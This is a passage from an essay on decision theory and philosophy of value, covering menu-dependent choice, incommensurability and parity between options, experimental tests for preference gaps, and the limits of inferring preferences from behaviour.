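The theorem has technical limits, but they do not affect an example with a few careers. Dubra and colleagues assume that the space of possible outcomes is compact, which is true of any finite list. McCarthy and colleagues show that in sufficiently large infinite spaces, independence and a standard form of continuity do not guarantee that such a set of functions exists.

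### The last apple

Using a set of functions still assumes that how music compares with law doesn't depend on what else is available. The economist Amartya Sen challenged this assumption with an example that *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses at length. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or nothing, and she politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one.

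Economists usually require that someone who picks an option from a large menu also picks it from any smaller menu that still contains it. The guest breaks this rule. Her first choice requires taking nothing to have a higher number than taking the apple, and her second requires the reverse. Her preferences are menu-dependent, meaning that how she ranks two options depends on what else is on offer. *Choosing and Describing* (Neumann 2007) examines another of Sen's examples, a person who always takes the second-largest piece of cake. Given two pieces, she takes the smaller, but when a still larger one is added, she takes the piece she just refused.

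In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concludes that judging whether choices are consistent requires looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms.

In another of Sen's cases, the menu matters because it carries information. A man accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but stays at home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura explain that he may have ranked the outcomes the same way throughout: tea in a house without cocaine, then staying at home, then tea in a house with cocaine. He learns from the longer menu which kind of house it is, so his choices can fit a single scale. This explanation doesn't work for the guest choosing an apple, who learns nothing about apples from the second one.

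Bossert and Suzumura explain the guest's choices by separating her preferences from the norm she follows. They represent the norm as a list of forbidden choices, each pairing a menu with an option that a person may not take from it. A choice then counts as rational if the option is at least as good as everything else the norm permits. The guest's norm forbids taking the only apple but allows taking one of two, so a ranking with the apple above nothing explains both of her choices.

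The method's weakness is that it works for any list of forbidden choices. Someone could make even erratic choices fit by treating everything the person did not choose as forbidden. Bossert and Suzumura do not recommend arbitrary norms, but an observer would need independent evidence that the guest follows a norm about taking the last apple before attributing one to her.

### Redescribing the options

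The other way to save the single scale is to describe the options more fully. The guest then has three possible outcomes instead of two: taking an apple and leaving one for others, taking nothing, and taking the last apple. If she ranks them in that order, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences on both occasions.

Neumann defends this approach and argues that Sen's inconsistencies disappear once the descriptions include every feature that matters to the decision. The description can include the plain fact that an apple is the last one in the basket, because a person has to notice this to follow a rule about last apples, but he does not want it to call an act "rude". Neumann accepts that the resulting notion of consistency is less demanding than the usual one.

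Redescribing outcomes can also make an apparent violation of the independence axiom consistent with it. A mother with one concert ticket and two equally deserving children may be indifferent about which child gets it, but prefer tossing a coin to giving it directly to either. This violates independence, which implies that a lottery between two equally good outcomes is just as good as each of them. If "getting the ticket after a fair toss" counts as a different outcome from "getting the ticket", her preference no longer violates the axiom.

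But if any difference at all can make two options distinct, any set of choices can be redescribed to fit a utility function, for example by assigning utilities to options such as "choosing A when offered A or B". Utility can even be defined over whole histories, with 1 for the sequence of events that actually happened and 0 for every other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. An observer might infer that she likes apples more, but a function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases fits just as well. Another such function would fit a person who chose by rolling dice, or a stone lying in a field. So the claim that people maximise some utility function over histories rules out no behaviour and can't be used to predict which fruit the shopper will buy next.

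This objection doesn't apply to the description of the guest's choice, because the description implies predictions that could turn out false. If she declines the last apple out of consideration for others, she should also decline the last biscuit, and she should eat the last apple when she is alone at home. To make these predictions, an observer must already have decided that it matters whether an item is the last one and that, for instance, the day of the week doesn't matter. He can't decide this without some idea of what she cares about. To that extent Sen is right even if Neumann's method succeeds, because her values determine which facts belong in the description, though the facts themselves may be neutral.

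Describing the options more fully also makes her values harder to learn. An observer may often see the guest choose between an apple and nothing, but he will less often see her make that choice when only one apple is left, a hungry child is at the table and the host grew the fruit himself. If the descriptions include every detail, each option occurs only once, and her past choices don't help predict her next one.

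### Promises and sums of rewards

In reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, researchers usually restrict utility much more tightly. They suppose that the utility of a sequence of events ξ is the sum of the rewards received at each moment:

U(ξ) = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T),

where s is the state of the world at a given moment, a is the action taken and R is the reward. An observer can learn a function like this from far less evidence, because the same state and action always earn the same reward.

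Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such a function cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise. Suppose that on Monday a man either promises to help his neighbour move house on Friday or makes no promise. On Friday he can help or go fishing, and his situation that day is otherwise the same whether or not he promised. He thinks helping is better if he promised and fishing is better if he did not. In each comparison, Monday's reward is the same on both sides and cancels out. The first comparison therefore requires R(Friday, help) > R(Friday, fish) and the second requires the reverse, so no such function can satisfy both.

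The difficulty disappears if the state on Friday includes a record of whether he promised. But then the designer has to know in advance which parts of the past matter. That is easy for a single promise but much harder for what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call narrative coherence, the value of a life whose parts make sense together. If the designer avoided the choice by recording the whole past in every state, utility functions could again fit any behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend intermediate formats such as reward machines, which let rewards depend on selected past events. The designer still has to select those events, and people's later choices can show that the selection was wrong.

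## Are some options incomparable, or is their ranking only vague or unknown?

The mathematics of incomplete preferences describes people's preferences without settling how their options compare in value. Philosophers have offered several accounts of hard comparisons, such as Raz's choice between music and law, and disagree about whether there is any ranking to discover.

### Why having many values does not settle it

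Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, explains that the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin called values incommensurable when people cannot fully realise them together. For example, learning the truth about a spouse's infidelity may make a person unhappy, and a just punishment may be unmerciful. Berlin concluded that any political ideology built around one fundamental value would sacrifice others. This differs from the view, often associated with him, that options cannot be ranked if they realise different values.

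A judge who accepts all this may still know that a light sentence would be better than a heavy one. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of value*, argue that any systematic account of how separate values bear on overall value begins with the Strong Pareto principle. Under this principle, an option that is better on one dimension and worse on none is better overall. The principle does not rank a career in music against one in law if music offers more beauty and law more service. A pluralist therefore needs a further premise either to rank the two careers or to conclude that they have no ranking.

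Regretting a choice does not show that the options were incomparable. In an example based on James Griffin's work, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who chooses two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate. She has no doubt that she prefers the vanilla, but she still misses the chocolate because more vanilla does not replace it. Moral dilemmas may not involve incomparable options either. In *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. Her dilemma may come from two equally strong obligations, in which case the obligations can be compared.

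### The small-improvement argument

The usual case for incommensurability relies on a different argument, which decision theorists first used against complete preferences. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. In a version by Chang that Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, examine, the small improvement is a ten-dollar rise in the clarinettist's salary:

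1. The career in music is neither better nor worse than the career in law.
2. The career in music with ten dollars more is better than the original career in music.
3. The career in music with ten dollars more is not better than the career in law.
4. So the original careers are not equally good either.

If the original careers were equally good, anything better than the music career would also be better than the law career. The better-paid music career would then be better than the law career, which contradicts the third premise.

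Hardly anyone would deny the second premise, as long as only the salary changes. The first and third premises have the same support. The careers have such different advantages that neither seems better, and ten dollars seems too little to change that. Someone who doubts that the first premise is literally true will probably doubt the third as well.

Dorr and colleagues suspect that the argument proves too much. Suppose the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs. A critic could object that this implies more than the chair meant, since if one candidate had taught a single extra class, her CV would have been slightly better, and so better than her rival's. The objection sounds pedantic. Raz himself says that his chooser "stands an equal chance of success in both" careers, without worrying that one more clarinet lesson would make the chances unequal.

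One possible explanation is that people often call options "equally good" when they fall into the same broad grade. If the grades are broad enough, all three careers fall into the same one, so the first and third premises are true but the second is false. If the grades are fine enough for ten dollars to matter, the second premise is true and one of the others is false. But this explanation assumes that a fine grading would rank music against law, which Raz denies.

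### A real gap or a fourth relation

Raz accepts that neither career is better, that they are not equal, and that no other comparison holds between them. He allows that language can also make comparisons indeterminate, but treats this as a separate phenomenon. He takes a careful chooser's judgement literally and does not need to introduce a new value relation.

Its main difficulty is that careers in music and law are sometimes easy to compare. A miserable, unsuccessful career as a clarinettist is plainly worse than a rewarding career as a lawyer. If we improve the musical career little by little, the two must become incomparable at some point, and it is hard to believe that an extra ten dollars could cause this.

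In *The possibility of parity* (2002), Chang turned this difficulty into an argument for parity, called the chaining argument. She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their fields are so different that they don't seem equally creative either. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. The next sculptor up differs from the last one only slightly and in one respect, and Chang holds that such a difference "cannot trigger incomparability where before there was comparability". So Mozart is comparable with that sculptor too and, by repeating this step, with every sculptor up to Michelangelo. If Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, but neither is better and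 they are not equal, a fourth relation must hold between them, which Chang calls parity. In her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), she had already argued that no two bearers of value are incomparable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Luke Elson and Henrik Andersson among the philosophers who object to the chaining argument. The argument resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, which starts from the claim that removing one grain never destroys a heap and concludes that a single grain is a heap. That resemblance is one reason to be suspicious of it. Chang's own view also implies that, somewhere in the series, one sculptor is less creative than Mozart and the next, who is only slightly better, is on a par with him. If a slight improvement can make that difference, it is unclear why it could not also turn comparability into incomparability.

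Parity also differs from equality. The original career in music may be on a par with law, and law on a par with the better-paid career in music, even though the better-paid career is better than the original. So a single scale cannot represent either parity or a preferential gap as a tie. Erik Carlson has argued that parity can be defined using only the relations of better, worse and equal. If he is right, Chang may have identified a real pattern but not a new basic relation.

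Derek Parfit imagined two poets and a novelist competing for a literary prize. The First Poet is neither better nor worse than the Novelist, and the Second Poet is slightly better than the First. Parfit denied that the Second Poet must therefore be better than the Novelist. He called the First Poet and the Novelist "roughly equal", and later described them as imprecisely equal. He thought this imprecision was "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts", rather than a result of vague words or ignorance.

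The imprecision has to belong to each comparison, not to each writer's score. If the First Poet scored from 60 to 80 and the Second from 61 to 81, their ranges would overlap almost entirely, and we could not tell from the ranges that the Second is definitely better. With imprecise comparisons, the Second Poet might beat the First by exactly 1, while the First Poet's lead over the Novelist is anything from −10 to 10. The Second Poet's lead over the Novelist is then anything from −9 to 11, so neither of them is definitely better.

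Critics find it hard to say what imprecise equality is. Chang thinks it means that one writer is better, although nobody can say by how much. Others think of it as a blurred form of equality. If Chang is right, the writers can be ranked after all.

### Preferences that reason permits

Wlodek Rabinowicz explains parity in terms of the preferences that people may rationally have. On his account, law is better than music if rationality requires people to prefer law, and the two are equally good if it requires them to be indifferent. They are on a par if rationality permits people to prefer either one. Two people who knew everything relevant could then choose differently without either being mistaken. Rationality would require everyone to prefer the better-paid career in music to the original one, but it wouldn't require anyone to prefer it to law.

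Given two options, a person can prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent between them, or have a preferential gap. Rationality might permit any combination of these four attitudes, as long as it permits at least one, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible value relations. Rabinowicz regards these as logical possibilities and accepts that other constraints may rule some of them out.

Dorr and colleagues object to one of the combinations. Suppose rationality permits people only to prefer law to music or to be indifferent between them. Law is then at least as good as music, because everyone must prefer it or be indifferent. Music is not at least as good as law, because some people may prefer law. But law is not better than music, because nobody is required to prefer it. Dorr and colleagues reject this result because they hold that if one thing is at least as good as another, and the second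 is not at least as good as the first, then the first is better. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept it.

He also needs to explain why both preferences are permissible. If his only explanation is that nothing ranks the careers, he has described incommensurability in terms of preferences without explaining it.

### The careers as a borderline case

John Broome thinks the problem is that "better than" is vague. Some men are clearly bald and some clearly are not, but for others there is no definite answer, and counting their hairs would not help. Similarly, Broome thinks that music is either better than law, worse than it or equally good, but that it is indeterminate which. If so, the first premise of the small-improvement argument is not true, because the chooser has concluded that music is not better than law when it is indeterminate whether it is.

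Dorr and colleagues point out that people make this mistake about other vague words, as when they say that a man with thinning hair is neither bald nor not bald but mean that he is not definitely either. Philosophers who describe hard comparisons also tend to hedge. Parfit writes that there are "no precise truths" about which is worse when one pain is longer and another more intense, and Raz speaks of a "small but definite" improvement. Andersson and Elson add that this account is economical, because everyone already accepts that words are vague. If vagueness explains the hard cases, we do not need to add gaps or a fourth relation.

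Chang replies that hard comparisons feel different from borderline cases. We can stipulate that a man with thinning hair counts as bald. But if someone stipulates that a career in music is better than one in law, we can still ask whether she is right, and people who disagree about it seem to disagree about something substantive. Dorr and colleagues answer that the line between good careers and the rest is certainly vague, yet disputes about where it falls seem just as substantive.

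Another objection to the vagueness view is that vagueness depends on how people use words. If so, a change in usage could apparently make a career in law better than one in music, which seems absurd. A defender of the view could reply that the change would only alter the meaning of "better", not the careers themselves.

Broome also has an argument that vagueness rules out incommensurability altogether. Imagine a series of legal careers, from dismal to splendid, and compare each with the same career in music. Suppose that careers in the middle of the series are incommensurable with music. The upper edge of this zone is presumably blurred, so for some careers near it, it is indeterminate whether law is better. For those same careers it is plainly false that music is better. Broome then applies his collapsing principle:

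If y is not better than x, and it is not determinately false that x is better than y, then x is better than y.

The principle implies that law is better in all of these supposedly borderline cases, so the zone's edge cannot be vague. Broome thinks any such zone would have a vague edge, and therefore concludes that there is no such zone.

The weak point is the principle, which Carlson (2004) calls dubious in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Carlson and Johan Gustafsson among the philosophers who have published counterexamples. Broome intends a version of the principle to hold for every comparative, including "heavier", and Dorr and colleagues give a counterexample about weight. In their example, a sculptor is soldering a 5-kilogram bronze crown onto a bronze statue that weighed 100 kilograms before she began. Partway through,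 it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue, and therefore whether the statue weighs 100 or 105 kilograms.

The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, but it is not determinately false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the collapsing principle, the statue therefore weighs more than 100 kilograms. By the same reasoning, it weighs less than the original bronze and the crown together, so less than 105 kilograms. But the statue includes either the whole crown or none of it, so it cannot weigh anything in between.

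Some philosophers have defended revised versions of the principle. If all these versions fail, hard comparisons may still be borderline cases, but Broome will not have shown that they must be.

### A complete ranking that nobody can see

Forrester (2022), in *Epistemicism and Commensurability*, argues that of any two good things, either one is determinately better or they are determinately equal, and that options appear incommensurable only because we do not know how they compare. He claims that this view leaves less structure unexplained than its rivals. For example, Broome compares a series of legal careers, ordered from worse to better, with a career in music. If some of the legal careers are incommensurable with the musical one, the series crosses two boundaries, one where incommensurability begins and one where it ends. If the ranking is complete, the series only has to pass from worse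 than the musical career to better than it. Forrester also argues that only ignorance adequately explains some facts about which options appear incommensurable.

Ignorance plausibly explains much of the difficulty of choosing a career, since nobody can foresee forty years of consequences. But even a chooser who could watch both lives in full before deciding might be unable to say which was better. For Forrester's view to be right, there would have to be an exact fact about how much beauty outweighs how much service, even if nobody had ever thought or acted in a way that revealed it. Dorr and colleagues find this no more incredible than the claim that one cent can make the difference between a good career and one that is not good. Someone who rejects sharp boundaries for vague words will find both claims incredible.

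### Completeness as a matter of logic

Dorr and colleagues defend completeness with a different argument. They argue that for any comparative in natural language, if two things can be compared in that respect at all, one is at least as good, tall or funny as the other. This principle, which they call Comparability, conflicts with both parity and Raz's view.

Their evidence comes from inferences that sound valid. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. It would not follow if the papers could be incommensurable. The sentence "Taylor's paper might be as good as Kyle's" also sounds fine when each paper is better in some ways and the speaker has no idea how they compare overall. This counts against a reply that a defender of gaps might give, that people who use "as good as" presuppose that the papers are comparable.

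A further argument depends on a principle called Strong Monotonicity: if x is good and y is not, then x is better than y. Suppose two careers in music differ in pay by ten dollars, and the better-paid one is just good enough to count as good while the other is not. If small-improvement cases can occur anywhere, some career in law is incommensurable with both.

- If that career in law is good, it is better than the worse-paid career in music.
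- If it is not good, the better-paid career in music is better than it.

Either way, the career in law is not incommensurable with both. A defender of gaps could reply that no small-improvement case includes careers on both sides of the line between good careers and the rest. But the same reasoning applies to "very good" and "extremely good", so the defender would have to rule out such cases at many other lines too. It is hard to see why music and law should stop being difficult to weigh against each other at exactly those points.

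The argument assumes that the career in law either is good or is not, even if it is a borderline case. Dorr and colleagues accept this assumption and say that anyone who rejects it for vague words has reason to doubt Comparability as well. Gustafsson instead rejects Strong Monotonicity for "good", because it conflicts with incomparability. *In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) also answers the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and maintains that incomparability is possible. One objection to rejecting the principle is that "any healthy person is healthier than anyone who isn't healthy" sounds true without exception. But in a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl derive further controversial conclusions from Comparability, and they acknowledge that opponents may treat these as reasons to reject it.

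### What unlimited data would deliver

Suppose an observer had a record of how every possible career would go, and of every judgement and choice that anyone would make about them. If Raz is right, the observer could rank some pairs of careers, but others would remain unranked however long he studied the record. If Chang is right, the observer could describe some or all of those remaining pairs as "on a par", but still could not arrange the careers on one scale. Parfit's view also implies real gaps in the ranking, unless Chang is right about what imprecise equality means. In that case the observer would find an order, but without exact distances between the options.

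On Rabinowicz's account, the observer could work out which preferences rationality permits. If these preferences were all complete, he would have a set of admissible rankings, much like the range of weights that earlier left music and law unranked. On Broome's view he would also have a set, in which each ranking is one acceptable way of making "better" precise. More data would not help him choose a ranking, because nothing in the careers or in the language settles which one to use.

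Forrester's view implies that there is a single complete ranking, but the observer might not find it. People who don't know how the careers compare will make choices that reflect their ignorance, and observing more of those choices won't necessarily reveal the ranking. Some theories of vagueness compatible with comparability hold that borderline cases have a hidden answer, which would give a single ranking, while others hold that they have no definite answer, which would give a set of admissible rankings.

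As with the earlier sets of utility functions, keeping only the comparisons on which every admissible ranking agrees leaves some pairs of options unranked, and these may be exactly the pairs that Raz considers incomparable. But for an unranked pair such as law and music, Broome accepts that either law is better, music is better or they are equal, and Raz denies this. If Raz is right, someone who ranks law above music has made a false claim. If Broome is right, they have decided something that the meaning of "better" leaves open, and if Forrester is right, they have made a guess that is either correct or incorrect.

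## What evidence could tell the two pictures apart?

Suppose that someone chooses law over music on Monday and music over law on Thursday, having learned nothing about either career in between. Psychologists and economists have many explanations for such reversals. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, list six common ones, including random error, limited attention, incomplete preferences and a deliberate wish to randomise, and investigate two more, exact indifference and learning. Five hypotheses matter most for the dispute about values:

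1. She has a stable ranking plus noise. She ranks the careers but sometimes slips, more often when they are close.
2. She has a stable ranking with gaps. It does not cover these two careers, so she has to pick in some other way.
3. She has context-dependent rankings, and something about Thursday made a different value relevant.
4. She constructs her preferences in answering, and the wording or order of the questions affected the result.
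5. She has a ranking that changes, and it changed between Monday and Thursday.

Only the first is fully consistent with the recoverable picture. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, defend a strong form of the third. They deny that people have any universal scale of value, and propose that people can compare options only in terms of covering values that reflect their goals, motivations or current state.

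The table gives the predictions for a hard choice, such as music against law, when the facts about the options stay the same.

| Test | Stable ranking plus noise | Stable ranking with gaps | Context-dependent rankings | Preferences constructed in answering | A ranking that changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question soon | Answers vary, most of all near a tie | Answers may vary inside a gap but not outside it | Same answer in the same context | Answers vary with passing cues, unless she remembers the first one | Usually the same answer |
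| Raise the stakes | Fewer slips | Gaps remain | Little effect, unless the stakes make another value relevant | More effort, but wording still matters | Little effect |
| Improve one option slightly | The split moves a little towards it | Perhaps no movement, depending on how she settles gaps | Movement if the improvement matters in that context | Movement if the question draws attention to it | Movement in line with her current ranking |
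| Reorder the questions | No systematic effect | No effect outside gaps, but perhaps an effect inside them | An effect only if the order changes the context | A systematic effect | No systematic effect |
| Let her practise | Fewer slips | Gaps remain, though she may form a habit of picking one option | Consistency within each context | Growing consistency around an early answer | No steady effect, unless practice changes her values |
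| Let her decline at a small cost | She rarely declines | She often declines inside a gap | She rarely declines once the context is clear | She may decline before she has formed a view | She rarely declines |
| Wait for years | About as many reversals as after a short wait | The same gaps | The same answer when the context returns | Answers depend on the new wording | More reversals the longer the wait |

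These hypotheses can be true together. A person might have gaps in her values, make occasional mistakes, and change slowly over her life, so an experiment usually measures how much each factor contributes.

Changes in a person's answers after a long delay are informative only when compared with changes after a short one. If she picks law with probability p each time, independently, two of her answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.9 that is 18 per cent, whether the second question comes after a week or after ten years. If answers differ 18 per cent of the time after a week but 30 per cent after ten years, random variation with a fixed p cannot explain the increase. Stigler and Becker would still say that experience had made the same tastes easier or harder to satisfy.

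An experimenter can test whether practice reveals a ranking or forms one by randomly dividing people into two groups and starting each with different examples. If practice reveals rankings people already had, the two groups should end up with much the same spread of choices. If the spread still differs between the groups, the starting examples helped form the rankings.

When preferences depend on how the question describes the options, a defender of completeness can limit the claim to one way of asking. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) mentions the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce, who made clear that he was studying preferences as people express them in choices, not in judgements. People may then have a complete ranking within each way of asking, but the recoverable picture requires a single ranking behind all of them.

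### Testing a small improvement

Small improvements seem to offer the most direct test, since an improvement should break a tie but need not close a gap. In the earlier example with weights on creativity and security, music and law both score 6.5 when creativity has a weight of 0.5. Half a point more security raises law to 6.75, a gain of 0.25. Suppose the chooser has a complete ranking with that weight, and chooses noisily according to the Boltzmann model with a sensitivity β of 1. She picks each of the original careers half the time, and picks the improved legal career with probability

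1 / (1 + exp(−0.25)) ≈ 0.56.

The improvement therefore moves the split from 50/50 to 56/44. An experimenter needs about 500 independent choices to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this shift, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Measuring the original split, instead of assuming it is 50/50, raises the requirement to about 1,000 choices without the improvement and 1,000 with it.

Independent choices are difficult to collect. A person who answers the same question 500 times will remember her earlier answers. Five hundred people can answer once each, but they may have different rankings. If half of them firmly prefer a career in music and half firmly prefer one in law, the split will stay at 50/50 when the legal career improves slightly. That result would look like a gap in people's rankings, even though each person firmly prefers one career.

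If the experimenter overcomes this, the simplest prediction for someone with a gap is that the improvement makes no difference, because she still does not rank the careers and picks either one half the time. But she might instead settle the gap by drawing a weight on creativity, w, uniformly at random between 0.4 and 0.6 each time someone asks, and choosing the career that scores higher. Music then scores 4 + 5w and the improved legal career scores 9.5 − 5.5w. Law scores higher when w is below about 0.524, which covers 62 per cent of the range. So the improvement changes her choices more than it changes those of the noisy chooser with a complete ranking.

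The experimenter also doesn't know how noisy people's choices are. A chooser with a complete ranking and a sensitivity of 2 would pick the improved legal career 62.2 per cent of the time, compared with 61.9 per cent for the chooser who draws weights. Telling those two apart would take more than 150,000 choices.

A larger improvement would make the two choosers easier to tell apart. A legal career that scores 6 for creativity and 9 for security beats music at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, so the chooser who draws weights would never pick music over it. The noisy chooser would still pick music about 12 per cent of the time. But a defender of gaps could allow for occasional slips, and a defender of complete rankings could say that slips disappear once the difference is large, so the experiment can refute one version of a hypothesis without refuting the others.

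Eliaz and Ok (2006) argued in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* that choices may nonetheless distinguish a tie (indifference) from a gap (indecisiveness). Suppose someone sometimes picks music and sometimes law, does the same with music and the improved legal career, but always picks the improved legal career over the original. The small-improvement argument implies that indifference cannot explain all three patterns.

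Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, develop this idea for random choices and acknowledge its limits. Their criterion depends only on whether a person ever picks an option, not how often. Someone who picks A over B 99 times in 100 therefore passes the test for indifference, though she more plausibly prefers A and occasionally makes a mistake. If people make enough mistakes to pick every option sometimes, all their choices are compatible with total indifference. Ok and Tserenjigmid also show that a standard model of noisy choice, which adds a random term to each option's fixed utility, can describe someone with incomplete preferences who chooses at random when her preferences don't rank the options.

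### Letting people decline

Forced choices alone cannot distinguish noise from gaps. Some experimenters therefore let people decline to choose, but charge a small fee to discourage them from declining without a reason. Dohmen and Gerasimou showed each participant fifteen menus of lotteries five times, without feedback, and let them put off any of the 75 decisions. According to *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), an earlier version of the study, the experimenters drew one decision at random for payment. A participant who had put that decision off then had to make it, and lost half a euro or half a pound. Putting off any one decision therefore cost less than a cent or a penny on average. Someone who had a favourite or was exactly indifferent could avoid that cost by choosing at once.

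*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) describes a model in which a person chooses only when a menu contains an option she prefers to all the others, and otherwise defers. The model predicts that the choices she does make will never contradict each other. But people who sometimes choose by mistake might also become more consistent if they deferred whenever two options were nearly equal, because that is when they are most likely to make mistakes.

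The earlier version of Dohmen and Gerasimou's study suggests that people might pay to defer a choice because they have no most preferred lottery or because they find it too tiring to identify one. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, add that people might defer because their preferences are unstable, they like to keep their options open, they like to randomise, or learning about the options takes time or effort. Some of these explanations are compatible with a complete ranking.

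In Nielsen and Rigotti's *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), participants ranked pairs of gambles, and could also say that they were indifferent or did not know. The experimenters estimated each participant's preferences from her rankings and used the estimate to choose for her in a question she never saw. She was therefore telling them which of her answers to rely on. About 40 per cent of participants left at least one pair unranked. Halevy and colleagues object that this scheme does not strictly reward honest answers. They also point out that a participant who would rather toss a coin than take either gamble has no way to get that preference into the estimate.

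Ties need a separate test, because someone with a tie and someone with a gap may both be willing to take either option. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let people select several gift-card bundles from a menu. If that menu was later drawn for payment, a person who had selected only some of the bundles could take any of those and keep her full cash payment, but lost part of it if she took another. If she had selected all of them, she received one at random, so someone with a favourite had a reason not to select every bundle. Because the scheme identifies ties by assuming that people maximise utility, it cannot by itself exclude gaps. A further test could add a small sum to one of two bundles that a person had selected. If they were tied, she should now select only the improved bundle. If she still selects both, she may have a gap.

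How long people take to choose is also evidence, but it is ambiguous. A gap might slow someone down, but so might two nearly equal scores. Gerasimou notes that people in his experiment may have taken longer when they selected more bundles simply because they had more boxes to tick.

### Ruling out every complete ranking

Halevy and colleagues work out what someone with complete preferences could do, then look for people who do something else. Participants see two shapes and can bet on which is larger. For each bet, they report what chance of winning the same prize would be as good to them as the bet, and they may give a range instead of a single figure. The experimenters then draw a chance at random. If it falls inside the range, the participant is equally likely to get the bet or the drawn chance.

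Someone who reports a range might still have complete preferences if she likes to hedge. But suppose she reports a range of 45 to 55 per cent for both bets.

1. The number 54 per cent is inside both ranges. So rather than simply take a 54 per cent chance, she has opted for a coin toss between that chance and the left-hand bet, and likewise for the right-hand bet.
2. If she likes to hedge, she should find an even mixture of those two coin tosses at least as good as the 54 per cent chance.
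3. The mixture gives her each bet with probability a quarter and the 54 per cent chance with probability a half. Exactly one of the bets wins, so her total chance of winning is 0.25 + 0.27 = 0.52.
4. She would therefore have to regard a 52 per cent chance of the prize as at least as good as a 54 per cent chance.

Nobody who wants the prize should accept that, so her answers do not fit complete preferences of this kind. The argument improves on the earlier tests because it makes few assumptions about how people choose when their preferences have gaps. But Halevy and colleagues designed the experiment to isolate gaps in belief. Everyone in it wants the money, and the only difficulty is seeing which shape is larger. A person might therefore fail this test and still know exactly how she ranks beauty against service.

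Nielsen and Rigotti separate beliefs from tastes by changing what participants know. In their main experiment, payment depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb, and participants might have had only a vague idea of the odds. In another, the experimenters told participants the probability. Any remaining gap in their preferences had to come from something else, such as uncertainty about how much risk they were willing to take. For example, if someone can't choose between two insurance policies because she doesn't know how likely she is to fall ill, medical information can help her, but it won't if she is unsure how much risk she can tolerate.

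### Why behaviour does not reveal motives by itself

These tests all assume that people generally choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without any such assumption. They imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. The observer tries to explain this behaviour, π, with a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. An explanation fits if p(R) = π.

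Suppose someone practises the clarinet every morning. On one account, she enjoys practising and does what she enjoys. On another, she hates it and always does what she most hates. On a third, she wants nothing and practises because that is how she behaves. Written as pairs of a planner and a reward, these accounts are (p, R), (−p, −R) and (p_π, 0), where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite and p_π is a planner that produces her behaviour π whatever the reward. The two reversals in the second account cancel out, so it gives the same behaviour as the first. All three accounts predict the same behaviour every morning for the rest of her life, and in any other situation.

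For any reward function, some planner turns it into her behaviour. The proof is trivial, since the planner p_π produces her behaviour π whatever the reward function is. Observers usually handle such problems by choosing the simplest explanation that fits, but the paper argues, surprisingly, that this does not work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as Yudkowsky measures complexity, by the length of the shortest program.

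- Take any account that fits, including the correct one. A short program can run it to find out what the person does in each situation, and then wrap that behaviour in a planner that ignores rewards. The account on which she wants nothing is therefore never much longer than the correct one.
- Adding two minus signs turns the correct account into its opposite, so those two have almost the same length.
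- The correct account is probably a good deal longer than the shortest. It has to describe people's biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments. The other two depend on measuring length in a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language that made the correct account the shortest, though they would first have to know which account was correct. Counting running time as well as length does not help, because the account without rewards runs about as fast as the behaviour itself.

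The mistake could be serious if a machine acts on what it infers, because a machine that settled on −R would try to bring about what the person least wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wants and when she is making a mistake.

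Looking inside the agent might supply some of the missing evidence. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has a better hand. If we could see that her reasoning used only the cards, or only his confidence, we would know which she wanted. But we would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards, and that requires interpretation too.

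This result is a problem for the recoverable picture even if the rest of that picture is true, since the reward functions in the proof already fit on a single scale. It is also a problem for critics who want to infer gaps in people's rankings directly from behaviour, because someone who declines to rank two careers may have a gap, or may have a complete ranking and a habit of declining to state it.

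### Assuming that people do well with limited means

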